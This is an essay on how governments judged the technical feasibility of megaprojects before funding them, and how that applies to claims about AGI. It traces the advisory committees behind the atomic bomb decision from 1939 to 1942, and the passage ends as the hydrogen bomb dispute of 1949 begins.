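# How governments have judged whether megaprojects were technically possible before committing to them, and what this means for claims about AGI

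## What a feasibility assessment asks, and whom governments ask

Governments sometimes pay for machines that nobody has built before, such as an atomic bomb, a rocket that carries people to the Moon, or a nuclear fusion power station. Before they spend the money, a president, minister or parliament needs a feasibility assessment, which is a judgement of whether anyone can build the proposed system, by when, at what cost, and how well it would work. Governments now need the same kind of advice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do, though definitions differ.

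The person who decides on a project usually cannot check the feasibility assessment. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) describes how physicists brought nuclear fission to President Roosevelt's attention when neither he nor anyone in his inner circle knew whether it had a military use. In lectures at Harvard in 1960, C. P. Snow, a chemist, novelist and British civil servant, complained that a handful of people make the "cardinal choices" of an industrial society in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. The historian Lisa Jardine recounts his complaint in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*.

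So the leader has to rely on someone else's judgment, and the people who know the most about a project often want it to go ahead. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that congressional committees far too often took their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money once Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Bartlett in its history of the advisory office Congress later created for itself.

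Experts do not always favour the project. In 1949 the US Atomic Energy Commission's own committee of scientists advised unanimously against developing the hydrogen bomb. According to Rigden, President Truman listened only to people who were eager to build it. A leader who cannot judge the science can still choose which scientists to hear. In June 1955 President Eisenhower raised the idea of halting nuclear tests with three men, including the physicist Edward Teller, and heard only opposition. By 1958 he had a science committee. One of its panels examined whether the United States could detect Soviet tests, how the two arsenals compared and how a ban would affect the American weapons laboratories. The committee then recommended a halt in principle, with one dissent. Eisenhower's own wish for a treaty had also grown by then, but the three men he consulted in 1955 would hardly have given him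 that recommendation.

### Five questions in one

"Is it feasible?" runs together at least five questions, and different people are competent to answer them.

1. Does known physics allow it?
2. Can engineers build it, with materials and methods that exist or that they can plausibly develop?
3. When would it be ready, and what would it cost?
4. Would it still work in use, against an opponent who tries to defeat it, or day after day with ordinary crews and ordinary maintenance?
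5. Is it worth having, given what else the money could buy?

Suppose a coastal state is considering a fence of underwater microphones across a strait, to detect every submarine that passes. A physicist says it is possible, because submarines make noise and water carries sound. The engineers say it probably is, since forty microphones have lasted three years on a seabed, though nobody has kept 4,000 working for ten. The contractor promises the fence in five years for $2 billion, but earlier seabed projects took twice as long as their builders promised. A naval officer who plays the enemy says the fence won't work, because the neighbouring state can tow cheap noise-makers through the strait and set off too many false alarms. The finance minister says the neighbour has only three submarines, which patrol aircraft could follow for a tenth of the price. If the prime minister asks only the physicist,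 and asks only whether the fence is feasible, the physicist can truthfully say yes.

A British dispute in 1942 concerned the fourth question. Nobody doubted that Britain could build bombers, but two scientists disagreed about how much damage they would do. Frederick Lindemann, the physicist closest to Winston Churchill, calculated that a concentrated bombing offensive could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within about eighteen months. Henry Tizard, the chemist responsible for speeding up the development of radar, checked the statistics and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. By Snow's account, the postwar survey showed that it had been ten times too high. Churchill did not know enough mathematics to choose between them, and Lindemann was his closer adviser. Snow concluded that no government should again leave one scientist in a position of isolated power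 among non-scientists, "whoever he is". Snow sided with Tizard, and Jardine is inclined to agree with him but notes that people still argue over which man was right.

The fifth question is political, and advisory bodies differ on whether to answer it. The US National Academies generally bring experts together to agree on a recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University quoted by the Congressional Research Service, objected that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do and would rather have the options, with the case for and against each. A practical reason to keep this question separate from the technical ones is that an adviser who thinks a weapon immoral or a waste of money may be tempted to call it impossible, and a leader who cannot check the physics will not notice. An adviser who wants the weapon built may be just as tempted to call it possible.

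### Whom governments ask

A standing body is a permanent group of advisers, set up before any particular question arises. Later proposals tend to be modelled on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which advised US presidents from 1957 to 1973. The Dwight D. Eisenhower Library's *U.S. President's Science Advisory Committee* (1975), a guide to the committee's records, describes a body of eighteen members with fixed terms that ran no programmes of its own. PSAC worked through small panels, which consulted scientists in industry, universities and government and reported to the full committee. This gave the president advisers who already knew one another, knew the classified information and could start at once.

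Permanent advisers can still have a stake in the projects they review. A strictly independent review is done by people who gain nothing whether or not the project goes ahead. PSAC's members and consultants had careers elsewhere, and its files include a memorandum on a possible conflict of interest and correspondence about one man's relationship to the Hughes Aircraft Company. Eisenhower seems to have held two views of scientists in government. In his farewell address, Eisenhower (1961) warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite", but shortly before his death he told his first science adviser that "this bunch of scientists" was among the few groups in Washington that seemed to be there to help the country and not themselves.

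A standing body's larger weakness is that it depends on the person it advises. Truman created a predecessor to PSAC in 1951 but never asked it for anything, and its members nearly resigned together. President Nixon abolished PSAC in 1973 after it questioned projects he supported. Today's equivalent, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), dates from 1990, and each administration recharters it and picks its members.

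JASON is another kind of standing body. It is a group of mostly academic scientists, many with security clearances, that has studied technical questions for the US government since about 1960. Its members keep their university posts and so depend less on any one agency for their income, but the group needs government sponsors to pay for its studies and a contractor to run its meetings. In 2019 the Pentagon moved to end that contract. The Federation of American Scientists found the reasoning obscure even to insiders, since many agencies used JASON and thought highly of its work. The agency responsible for US nuclear warheads stepped in to keep the group going, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Decision to Renew Jason Science Advisors Contract is the Right Call* (2019) reported. The arrangement remains precarious. In a May 2026 notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for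 JASON Recompete*, the Pentagon put the membership at about 70 and sought organisations to manage the group after the existing contract expired that August.

An ad hoc panel forms to answer one question and then dissolves, so its members don't have to deal with the consequences of their forecast. Whoever convenes it is free to choose people who fit the problem exactly, but that freedom also allows them to choose people who will give the answer they want. They may also choose members for reasons that have little to do with the subject. According to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, when Roosevelt formed a committee on uranium in 1939, he turned to scientists inside the government because the matter was secret and because his administration and the scientific community did not much trust each other.

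The agency or company that would carry out a project can also assess it in-house. Its staff have the test data and know where the last prototype broke, which outsiders may take months to learn. But their jobs depend on the answer, which was Bartlett's complaint. A similar problem arises with AGI. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) observe that political leaders have often deferred on AGI questions to an overlapping community of computer scientists, think-tank researchers and heads of technology companies. Surveying a whole field only partly solves the problem, because people who think a goal is hopeless seldom join the field or answer its questionnaires. Fisher and Severini note that in one well-known survey on when human-level AI would arrive, 31% of those approached replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised.

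National academies and professional societies offer a strong reputation and a wide range of expertise. Congress chartered the US National Academy of Sciences in 1863 to investigate any scientific subject "whenever called upon" by a government department, and to take no payment beyond its expenses. The limit on payment protects it from accusations of selling its opinion, but its charter also means that it waits to be asked. Frank Jewett, its president during the Second World War, compared it to a doctor waiting for clients and thought that its most valuable asset was "the authority of distinction without power". An academy may therefore say nothing about the largest technical decision of its day if nobody asks it. A professional society is freer to speak up, but many of its members may work in the field that the project would fund.

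Legislatures have a particular difficulty because most proposals come from the executive, which brings its own experts. To address this, Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which began advising it in the 1970s. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. OTA produced some 750 reports and papers, and it set out a technology's likely effects and the available options without recommending a policy. Supporters and critics agreed that it was slow. A full report could take eighteen months or more, and some appeared after Congress had decided. Critics also accused OTA of bias and of duplicating other agencies' work, and Congress stopped its funding in 1995. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has since taken over part of this work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

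A foreign government may know something that no domestic adviser does, because its own scientists have already tried the work. It is also a useful check on local enthusiasm, because it gains nothing from the other country's contracts. But it shares only what suits it. In the spring of 1940 the British physiologist Archibald Hill came to Washington ready to propose an exchange of war research, but had to go home to press for permission because London hesitated to give secrets to a neutral country. A foreign government can also have its own reasons for wanting an ally to commit money or a rival not to.

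### Good assessments and good outcomes

Grading advisers by how projects turned out is a mistake. Two projects that Mohsin (2026) discusses in *The Science of Moonshots* show why. When the Human Genome Project formally began in 1990, many researchers objected that the existing method of reading DNA could never scale up to the whole human genome. When the European Human Brain Project set out to simulate a whole human brain on a computer, scientists objected that the necessary technology did not exist and was not close. The first project funded better sequencing technology and reached its goal. The second ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, having produced useful neuroscience but not the simulation it had set out to build.

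Critics raised much the same objection both times, and both times they were right about existing technology. Judging them by outcome would make the first group look foolish and the second wise. Mohsin argues that successful projects have a clear goal and a clear route to it, but the genome project had no clear route at the start either, so this rule is easier to apply afterwards than before. It would be fairer to judge the critics by what they could have known at the time, including whether anyone had worked out how much faster and cheaper sequencing needed to become and whether there was a credible way to get there.

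Similarly, an adviser who gives a project one chance in five has not made a mistake if it succeeds. If the adviser gives those odds to ten projects, about two should succeed, and only a series of such forecasts can show whether the odds were accurate. For a single project, we can judge mainly the reasoning, including which evidence the advisers had, whether they asked for what was missing, and whether they found the hard part. By this standard the 1942 bombing estimate was poor, whatever one thinks of the later survey. Tizard found the discrepancy at the time, from the same paper, and the physicist Patrick Blackett later regretted that the critics had failed to make people believe "our simple arithmetic".

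The choice of cases also distorts the picture. Mohsin names the three ambitious programmes that come most readily to mind as the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the Human Genome Project, all of which succeeded. When an official turns down a proposal after two meetings, the record is at most a memorandum, and usually no historian studies it. Nobody can say whether the refusal was right unless another country builds the project. Anyone who learns only from famous projects will probably overestimate how often bold proposals succeed and underrate the advisers who said no. Well-documented failures and cancellations, such as the American supersonic airliner, correct this only in part, because those projects also had to get far enough to become famous.

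The surviving records are still good enough to put the same questions to each case:

- Who asked for the assessment, and which of the five questions did they ask?
- Who answered, and what did they stand to gain or lose?
- What evidence did they have: a theory, a laboratory result, a working prototype, or only the word of the people proposing the project?
- Did the answer come before or after the commitment, meaning the decision after which stopping becomes politically or financially costly? The Spectator (1961), reviewing Snow's lectures, thought such decisions irreversible in practice. A government can keep its freedom for longer through staged commitment, in which it releases money in steps and each step depends on a technical result agreed in advance.
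- How did the forecast compare with the outcome, taking physics, engineering, date and cost, and performance in use separately? An adviser can be right that a machine will work and wrong by twenty years about when.

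## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1942

Late in 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it, which physicists named fission. Each split releases energy and a few new neutrons, and if enough of those split other atoms, they start a chain reaction. A slow, controlled one might run a power station, and a very fast one would be a bomb. But only about one uranium atom in 140 is uranium-235, the kind that splits readily, and nobody knew how to extract it in quantity because it is chemically identical to the rest.

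Four years later, on 28 December 1942, President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories for bomb material. In between, British and American committees assessed the idea at least six times. The committees' answers differed partly because the science advanced and partly because the people who commissioned them asked different questions.

### The Uranium Committee

The US Navy was the first to hear about the possibility of an atomic bomb, in March 1939, when George Pegram, a physicist at Columbia University, arranged for his colleague Enrico Fermi to meet Navy representatives. They expressed interest and asked for further news, but nothing else came of the meeting, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the project. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, then persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President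 Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, took the letter to the White House in October. *The S-1 Committee* (2017), by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes Roosevelt's summary of Sachs's aim: "to see the Nazis don't blow us up".

Roosevelt appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with an ordnance officer each from the army and navy. It met on 21 October 1939 and reported on 1 November that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible. Smyth thinks that a memorandum by Szilard was more or less the basis of the discussion, so the president's first official assessment came largely from the man who had lobbied for it. Szilard was frightened of Germany, which could have biased his advice even though he had no contract to win.

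The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The army and navy took until February 1940 to transfer $6,000, and by November the researchers had spent about $3,200 of it. By the time the committee met in April 1940, it had learned that uranium-235 was responsible for the fission caused by slow neutrons, and that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was reportedly working on uranium. It still made no definite recommendation, because a measurement at Columbia would soon show whether graphite was suitable for a chain reaction.

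The committee was deciding which experiment to pay for next. Nobody had required it to find out whether a bomb could be ready in time for the war, what it would cost, or what information would settle the matter. Waiting for a cheap measurement is often sensible, and even Fermi had thought in 1939 that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". But according to the National Academies, university researchers had good reason by the spring of 1940 to think that concentrated uranium-235 would explode, and proving it would take far more money and organisation than Briggs had.

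In June 1940 the committee came under Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution of Washington and had just persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee. Bush removed the military members and, for security, barred foreign-born scientists from membership. This excluded Szilard, Fermi and Eugene Wigner, who were among the best-informed people in the country, although members still consulted some of them informally. Funding grew slowly. By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects totalling about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars.

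### Britain asks about a bomb

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a short memorandum for the British government. Most physicists had supposed that a bomb would need tons of uranium, which no aircraft could carry. Frisch and Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235 might be enough. Their figure was much too low, but an aircraft could still carry fifty times that amount, so the error did not change the conclusion that a bomb could be delivered by air. The memorandum also shifted the discussion from uranium in general to a particular weapon whose feasibility others could check.

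The government responded by setting up a group of scientists under the code name MAUD. Physicists and chemists at Liverpool, Oxford, Cambridge and Birmingham measured how uranium behaved and tested ways of separating its isotopes. In July, the MAUD Committee (1941) told the government that it had begun "with more skepticism than belief" and had become convinced as the work went on. This claim has some weight because the members had spent a year on experiments that could have shown them to be wrong, although a committee can also claim past scepticism to make its conversion more impressive.

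The committee answered each part of the feasibility question separately. It considered the physics sound and estimated that about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. To illustrate this for ministers, it described the destruction in Halifax, Nova Scotia, where a munitions ship had blown up in 1917. It estimated that a plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. The committee got its date from Imperial Chemical Industries, which consulted an engineer at Metropolitan-Vickers and thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee also answered the objection that the war might end first, arguing that no country would want to be without such a weapon afterwards.

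Its members acknowledged that "the main principle cannot be tested on a small scale", which was the largest gap in their evidence. Uranium-235 explodes only above a certain amount, so nobody could test the idea by building a miniature bomb. They were less cautious about engineering. They wrote that separating the uranium did "not appear unduly difficult as a piece of chemical engineering", and their date assumed that no major unforeseen difficulty would arise. The method they chose forces a uranium gas repeatedly through a very fine barrier. In 1942 the barrier proved so hard to make that American planners ranked the method lower for a time.

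### Three American reports in six months

Meanwhile, Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large physics laboratory at Berkeley, was complaining that Briggs moved too slowly. His laboratory had just identified plutonium, a new element that a uranium reactor could make and that might also serve as an explosive. In April 1941, according to Goldberg (1995) in *Big Science*, Bush wanted to know whether to push uranium research hard or suspend it for the rest of the war and move the physicists to radar and other weapons that would certainly be useful. He asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review.

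Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, chaired the review. Its members included Lawrence, who had campaigned for more uranium work and whose laboratory was likely to receive some of the money. The committee's main task was to say whether the science and the likelihood of useful applications in defence justified "larger funds and facilities and more pressure". Because this was a question about the budget for a whole field, the committee could and did answer yes without settling whether anyone would have a bomb in time.

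In its report of 17 May 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee considered three military uses of fission. Aircraft might scatter radioactive material over enemy territory, but no earlier than 1943. Reactors might drive ships about three years after the first chain reaction. Atomic bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945". The committee asked for six months of intensified work, at a cost that Goldberg puts at $350,000, followed by another review around November. It acknowledged that the results might then justify dropping the effort. To show that the subject was important, the committee cited the apparently unanimous view of those in America and Britain who had studied fission closely. This evidence was weaker than it seemed, because people who thought fission had no military use had little reason to study it closely.

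Bush was deciding whether to take physicists off radar work, and he had hoped for proof that uranium would matter in the coming war. The report instead requested more research. The Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), adds a technical reason to doubt the report. The committee had discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons, which suggested that it had not yet worked out how an explosion would happen. Bush added engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories and Westinghouse and asked for a second review from an engineering standpoint. On 11 July the enlarged committee endorsed the first report and admitted that it could promise no immediate applications.

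A few days later Bush received a draft of the MAUD report through his committee's London office. Smyth and the Department of Energy agree that he and his deputy James Conant, the president of Harvard, saw the draft that summer without relying on Briggs. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History repeats a well-known story that the British findings stayed in Briggs's safe until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who worked in Britain, flew to Washington and discovered that Briggs had shown them to nobody. Oliphant's visit does seem to have roused Lawrence and others. Conant had wanted to put off work on uranium until the war was over, but he gave way in September after Compton and Lawrence put the case for a specific weapon to him. The museum's *Moving Forward* (2014) attributes these words to him: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

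The British draft led Bush to set better questions for the third review. He told Compton to address how much uranium a bomb would need and how destructive it would be, partly to check the British results. He also enlarged the committee again, adding two chemists and the chemical engineer Warren Lewis. In its report of 6 November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee covered the chance of success, the destructive effect, the time and the cost. It called a fission bomb "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It estimated that a bomb would need 2 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235, that the separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million, and that other costs would come to about $30 million. It concluded that, with all possible effort, a significant number of bombs might be ready in three or four years.

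The physics had improved since May, with new measurements of uranium-235 and more confidence that it could be separated. But much of the difference between the first report and the third came from the instructions given to Compton's group. In May the group had ranked the bomb third among possible uses of uranium, but six months later it was the only use Bush had asked about.

Smyth calls the third report and the British one independent evaluations, because nobody gave the Academy committee the MAUD report. This somewhat overstates the committee's independence. Compton and Lawrence had talked to Conant, who had read the MAUD draft, and the committee's report mentions a British estimate of the blast that its members had heard of but not seen. But the committee rejected that estimate as too high and expected only about a fifth as much destruction per kilogram as MAUD did. Since the committee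 was willing to disagree with the British, its agreement on the main point still provides some independent confirmation.

### What Roosevelt approved, and when

On 9 October 1941, four weeks before Compton delivered the third report, Bush went to see Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. He summarised the British findings, discussed what a bomb project might cost and how long it might take, and stressed how uncertain all of it was. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what price, but to come back for permission before starting production.

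So the first American commitment rested on a foreign assessment, and the domestic assessment came afterwards as confirmation. Goldberg writes that Bush used the third report "as a warrant" for reorganising the uranium work. The plan was already taking shape when Bush sent the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned the report on 19 January 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and the advice that Bush keep it in his own safe.

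This arrangement gave Bush great influence. He decided when to ask the Academy, rewrote the question until the answer was useful, chose the engineers he thought were missing, and explained the result to a president who could not check it. On Roosevelt's instructions, he limited policy discussion to six people, of whom only he and Conant were scientists. His position resembled in some ways that of Lindemann, the Churchill adviser C. P. Snow warned about. One difference is that Bush had reason to be sceptical, because he ran a large programme of other weapons research that was competing for the same physicists. Another is that he kept commissioning reviews from people who could have contradicted him, and he passed on their doubts. Roosevelt had designed neither safeguard and was fortunate to have an adviser who provided them.

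Roosevelt's October limit worked for a while as a form of staged commitment, allowing research but not factories. But it had no agreed test for moving to the next stage, and the war created pressure to move on. On 9 March 1942 Bush reported that the bomb looked more powerful than he had believed, that it would need less material, and that production seemed more certain. Roosevelt replied two days later that the work should go ahead "with due regard to time", adding that time was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

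### Several routes at once

By May 1942 scientists were working on four ways to make bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. Gaseous diffusion passed a gas through barriers, the centrifuge method spun it, and the electromagnetic method bent a beam of charged atoms with magnets. The fourth method was to build a reactor, then called a pile, and extract plutonium from its uranium. Bush told Conant to meet the leaders of the uranium work and recommend what to do about all of them, whatever the cost. On 23 May they recommended taking all four to pilot plants and full production planning, because they could not identify a front-runner and did not dare to drop any.

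Backing several methods at once reduced the risk of failure. If each of four methods has an even chance of working, independently of the others, a government that backs one fails half the time, while a government that backs all four fails one time in sixteen. The real odds were worse than this calculation suggests because the methods did not fail independently. They needed the same scarce materials and engineers, and if uranium-235 had turned out not to explode, all three separation methods would have been useless. Plutonium partly protected against that risk.

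A less flattering reason for funding every method was that the committee comparing them included the men who led the work: Lawrence (the electromagnetic method), Compton (the pile) and Harold Urey (diffusion and centrifuges). Each could assess the others' difficulties, but none was likely to recommend closing his own project, and funding them all avoided an argument. In the autumn, though, the committee briefly considered putting all the money into Lawrence's method, until Conant talked them out of it.

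Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In November he and Conant recommended cancelling the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trial runs, and building full-scale plants for the other three methods without building pilot plants first. Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to build and run the plutonium works. DuPont's managers pointed out that nobody had yet shown that a chain reaction would work. They said the company could mass-produce plutonium by 1945 at best, and they thought the chances of that were low. The managers did not want the job and so had reason to make it sound difficult, but the date they gave turned out to be about right.

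### The Lewis review

Before acting on the November decisions, Groves ordered another review. On 18 November he appointed a committee under Warren Lewis of MIT to examine the project as a manufacturing problem. The project had lacked a review by engineers, but this one was hardly independent. Lewis had signed the Academy's third report a year earlier, and the three other members who took part came from DuPont, the company Groves was trying to recruit. He may have hoped that a tour of the laboratories would persuade them as well as inform him.

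In about two weeks they travelled from New York to Chicago, Berkeley and back to Chicago. Bush (1942) reported their conclusions to the president's policy group in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*. They judged that gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance of success and would need a plant costing about $150 million. The pile was more uncertain but might produce material soonest, for about $100 million. Lawrence gave an impassioned presentation on the electromagnetic method, but they concluded that it could not make militarily useful quantities unless each unit's output rose about fivefold. They therefore recommended only a small $10 million plant to supply samples for physicists. They also passed on the physicists' estimate that uranium-235 was at least 95% likely to be explosive.

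One committee member, Crawford Greenewalt, was at the University of Chicago on 2 December when Fermi's pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. This was the most important experimental result of the period, but it played almost no part in the committee's advice. The committee had already drafted its report, according to a Department of Energy account, and Groves had told DuPont on 1 December to start design and construction. In a properly staged programme, the money would have been released only after the experiment succeeded. Groves judged that waiting a few weeks or months would be worse than building a plant that failed, and Fermi's earlier measurements had made the experiment's success very likely.

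Conant disagreed with the low ranking of the electromagnetic method because diffusion could produce nothing until the entire plant was running. On 10 December he and the Lewis committee agreed on a compromise. Bush's report, dated 15 December, asked for $315 million on top of the $85 million already available, and Roosevelt approved the programme on 28 December. It is hard to say which decision committed the government. According to the Department of Energy's history, no single decision created the project, and the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. But stopping that January would have meant sending some scientists back to other work, while stopping after December 1942 would have meant abandoning construction sites in several states.

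Events over the next two years overturned the Lewis committee's ranking. All the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb went through the electromagnetic plant, which the committee had ranked last and the project later enlarged many times over. The plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb came from piles. MAUD had dismissed both methods in 1941 and relied entirely on diffusion, which in the end supplied partly enriched uranium for the electromagnetic plant to finish enriching. Very good engineers and physicists, looking at the same evidence, had twice failed to predict which methods would work best, but the project did not depend on their choice because it funded several routes.

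### The estimates and the outcome

| Assessment | Uranium-235 for a bomb | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Academy of Sciences, May 1941 | No figure | About $2 million to reach a usable chain reaction; no figure for a bomb | Hardly before 1945 |
| MAUD Committee, July 1941 | About 11 kg | £5 million (about $20 million) for a separation plant | Material for the first bomb by the end of 1943 |
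| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | $50–100 million for separation, about $30 million for the rest | Three or four years, with all possible effort |
| Bush, December 1942 | About 25 kg | About $400 million for the whole programme | Small chance before June 1944, good chance by mid-1945 |
| Outcome | Roughly 60 to 90 kg in the Hiroshima bomb, depending on the account | About $2.2 billion | Test in July 1945, use in August |

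The cost estimates were far too low. The Academy committee's total of at most $130 million was too low by a factor of about seventeen. Bush's estimate, made only two and a half years before the bomb was ready, was too low by a factor of more than five. Both had warned that their figures were little better than guesses, and Bush wrote that unknown factors made even an approximate estimate impossible. Goldberg estimates that the project employed more than 160,000 people at its peak, and writes that when Groves took over, nobody, including Bush, had a realistic idea of how much construction it would require.

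Even a fiftyfold range in the amount of uranium did not trouble Compton's committee, which explained that a larger bomb would also be more destructive, so the weapon would be decisive at either end of the range. This was a good argument that a bomb was possible and worth having, but it was little help in estimating the cost. During 1942 the estimated size of a useful bomb rose from 5–10 kilograms to around 25, and Bush gave this as one reason for the higher budget, since a steady supply of larger bombs needed larger plants.

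Roosevelt's decision did not depend on the numbers that were wrong. In late 1941 he was choosing whether to spend a few million dollars on trial equipment and measurements, with the option of stopping later. Had he known then that the full cost would be $2 billion, he would very probably still have gone ahead, because he thought the alternative might be a German bomb. A cost estimate matters when some plausible figure would change the decision, and in this case there may have been none. Few peacetime projects are like that. A supersonic airliner that costs seventeen times the estimate is a commercial disaster even if it flies well. Hardly anyone could see the bomb's budget, either. Bush moved it into the army's accounts partly to avoid asking Congress, so no committee ever compared the rising cost with the original estimate.

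An error about the date, however, could have reversed the decision. A bomb that would take until 1950 was of no use against Hitler, and Bush told the policy group in December 1942 that without the highest priority for materials, delays might make it inadvisable to continue for wartime purposes. The Americans mostly predicted the date well. The estimate of three or four years from November 1941 was correct, and so was Bush's "good chance" of starting production by the middle of 1945. The report that disappointed Bush in May 1941 also had the right year, while MAUD, which impressed him, was about a year and a half too early. But the May report had reached 1945 by adding up rough allowances for steps that were not yet understood, and the British had much stronger evidence that a bomb would work, so the May report's more accurate date does not make it the better assessment. For a time Bush shared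 MAUD's optimism about the date as well as the physics. In June 1942 he and Conant sent Roosevelt a report that predicted a bomb by early 1944, and it was December before Bush considered even June 1944 very unlikely.

Even good assessors missed one large problem. In the summer of 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, found that their planned method for detonating a plutonium bomb would not work. By then the project had committed more than $500 million to plutonium. They had done little work on the only alternative, and they reorganised the laboratory within two weeks to pursue it. It succeeded a year later. If it had failed, historians might now call the decision to skip the pilot plants reckless.

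### Germany's answer

German scientists had started earlier, and they included Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. The German army took up uranium research in 1939. Early in 1942 it concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the work. That June Heisenberg and others told Albert Speer, Hitler's new armaments minister, much the same. Speer later said they asked for so little money that he offered them more. For the rest of the war German researchers worked on a small scale towards a controlled chain reaction, which they never achieved.

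Goldberg explains the decision by German leaders' beliefs about the war. They expected to win quickly, so a weapon several years away had no use. They were also confident that German science led the world, so they could not imagine anyone else building a bomb in time if their own scientists could not. The American planners assumed the opposite. Compton's committee wrote in May 1941 of "a struggle which may continue for a decade or more", and everyone in Washington assumed that the Germans were ahead. Given these different assumptions, an estimate that a bomb was three or four years away would lead the American government, but not the German one, to start at once.

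Heisenberg's defenders say that he and his colleagues let the project stay small because they did not want to give Hitler such a weapon. After the war, Heisenberg condemned the use of atomic bombs. Preston (2017), in a student paper on the controversy, presumes that Heisenberg made such statements to clear himself and his colleagues of having tried to build one for Germany. The statements were certainly convenient for him after Germany's defeat, and nobody can now check what he privately wanted in 1942. His request to Speer for little money is equally consistent with moral reluctance and with the possibility that he did not believe in the project and was afraid of promising a result to a dictatorship.

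Others blame scientific mistakes. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who was scientific head of the Allied mission to find the German programme, thought the German scientists had misunderstood how a bomb would work. In August 1945, while British officers were secretly recording the captured scientists, Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news from Hiroshima and told a colleague that a bomb needed many times more uranium than it does. This makes it hard to believe he was hiding a good design. It doesn't explain why he had never done the calculation properly, and he may have lacked the ability, the interest or the willingness.

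The size of the project also mattered. Even with $2.2 billion and an industry undamaged by war, the United States did not have a bomb ready until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. An official in Berlin who was told in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war received an accurate forecast, even if the reasoning behind it was poor. Some combination of Goldberg's explanation and Germany's shortage of resources seems enough to account for the decision, without settling what Heisenberg felt.

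On 9 March 1942, when the German army was already losing interest in the bomb, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that he had "no indication of the status of the enemy program" and had taken no definite steps to find out (Bush, 1942, *Bush-FDR Letter*). In December he told the policy group that Germany might be six months to a year ahead, because work had begun there in 1939 and the Germans had increased the output of a Norwegian plant making heavy water, which is useful in some reactors. He admitted that comparisons were "nearly pure speculation". Two countries had carefully assessed the bomb, but nobody had made a comparable assessment of the German programme, although fear of it was the main reason for the hurry. In June 1943 Bush was still telling Roosevelt that the Americans might be behind. Goldberg writes that by the end of 1944 it was clear that there would be no German bomb, and that work on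 the American one then went faster.

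## The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super and expected to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. Physicists had discussed the idea since 1942 but had done little work on it since the war. By Edward Teller's count, three senior physicists had spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949.

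A 1946 conference at Los Alamos concluded that Teller's design would probably work. This was an in-house study, and Teller, the weapon's chief enthusiast, helped write the report. In 1947 Enrico Fermi said the work needed a theorist as able as Teller but "with a high degree of pessimism" about the weapon. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), the main scholarly history of the dispute, presumes he meant that Teller was too committed to the weapon to judge its feasibility.

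### The question and the committee

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons programme, had a standing panel of nine scientific advisers called the General Advisory Committee. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos during the war. The other members included Fermi, James Conant, the Columbia physicist Isidor Rabi, Caltech president Lee DuBridge, and two members from industry. Few groups knew more about nuclear weapons. No member stood to win a contract, but the committee favoured smaller and more numerous atomic bombs, which competed with the Super for reactors and staff. Conant also feared that faith in a superweapon would undermine his case for larger conventional forces in Europe.

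On 21 October the commission asked the committee whether to concentrate on atomic bombs or pursue the Super. It also asked how many scientists and how much plant and money the Super would require, whether the United States would use one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing weapons. The commission was therefore asking scientists about military value and national policy as well as engineering.

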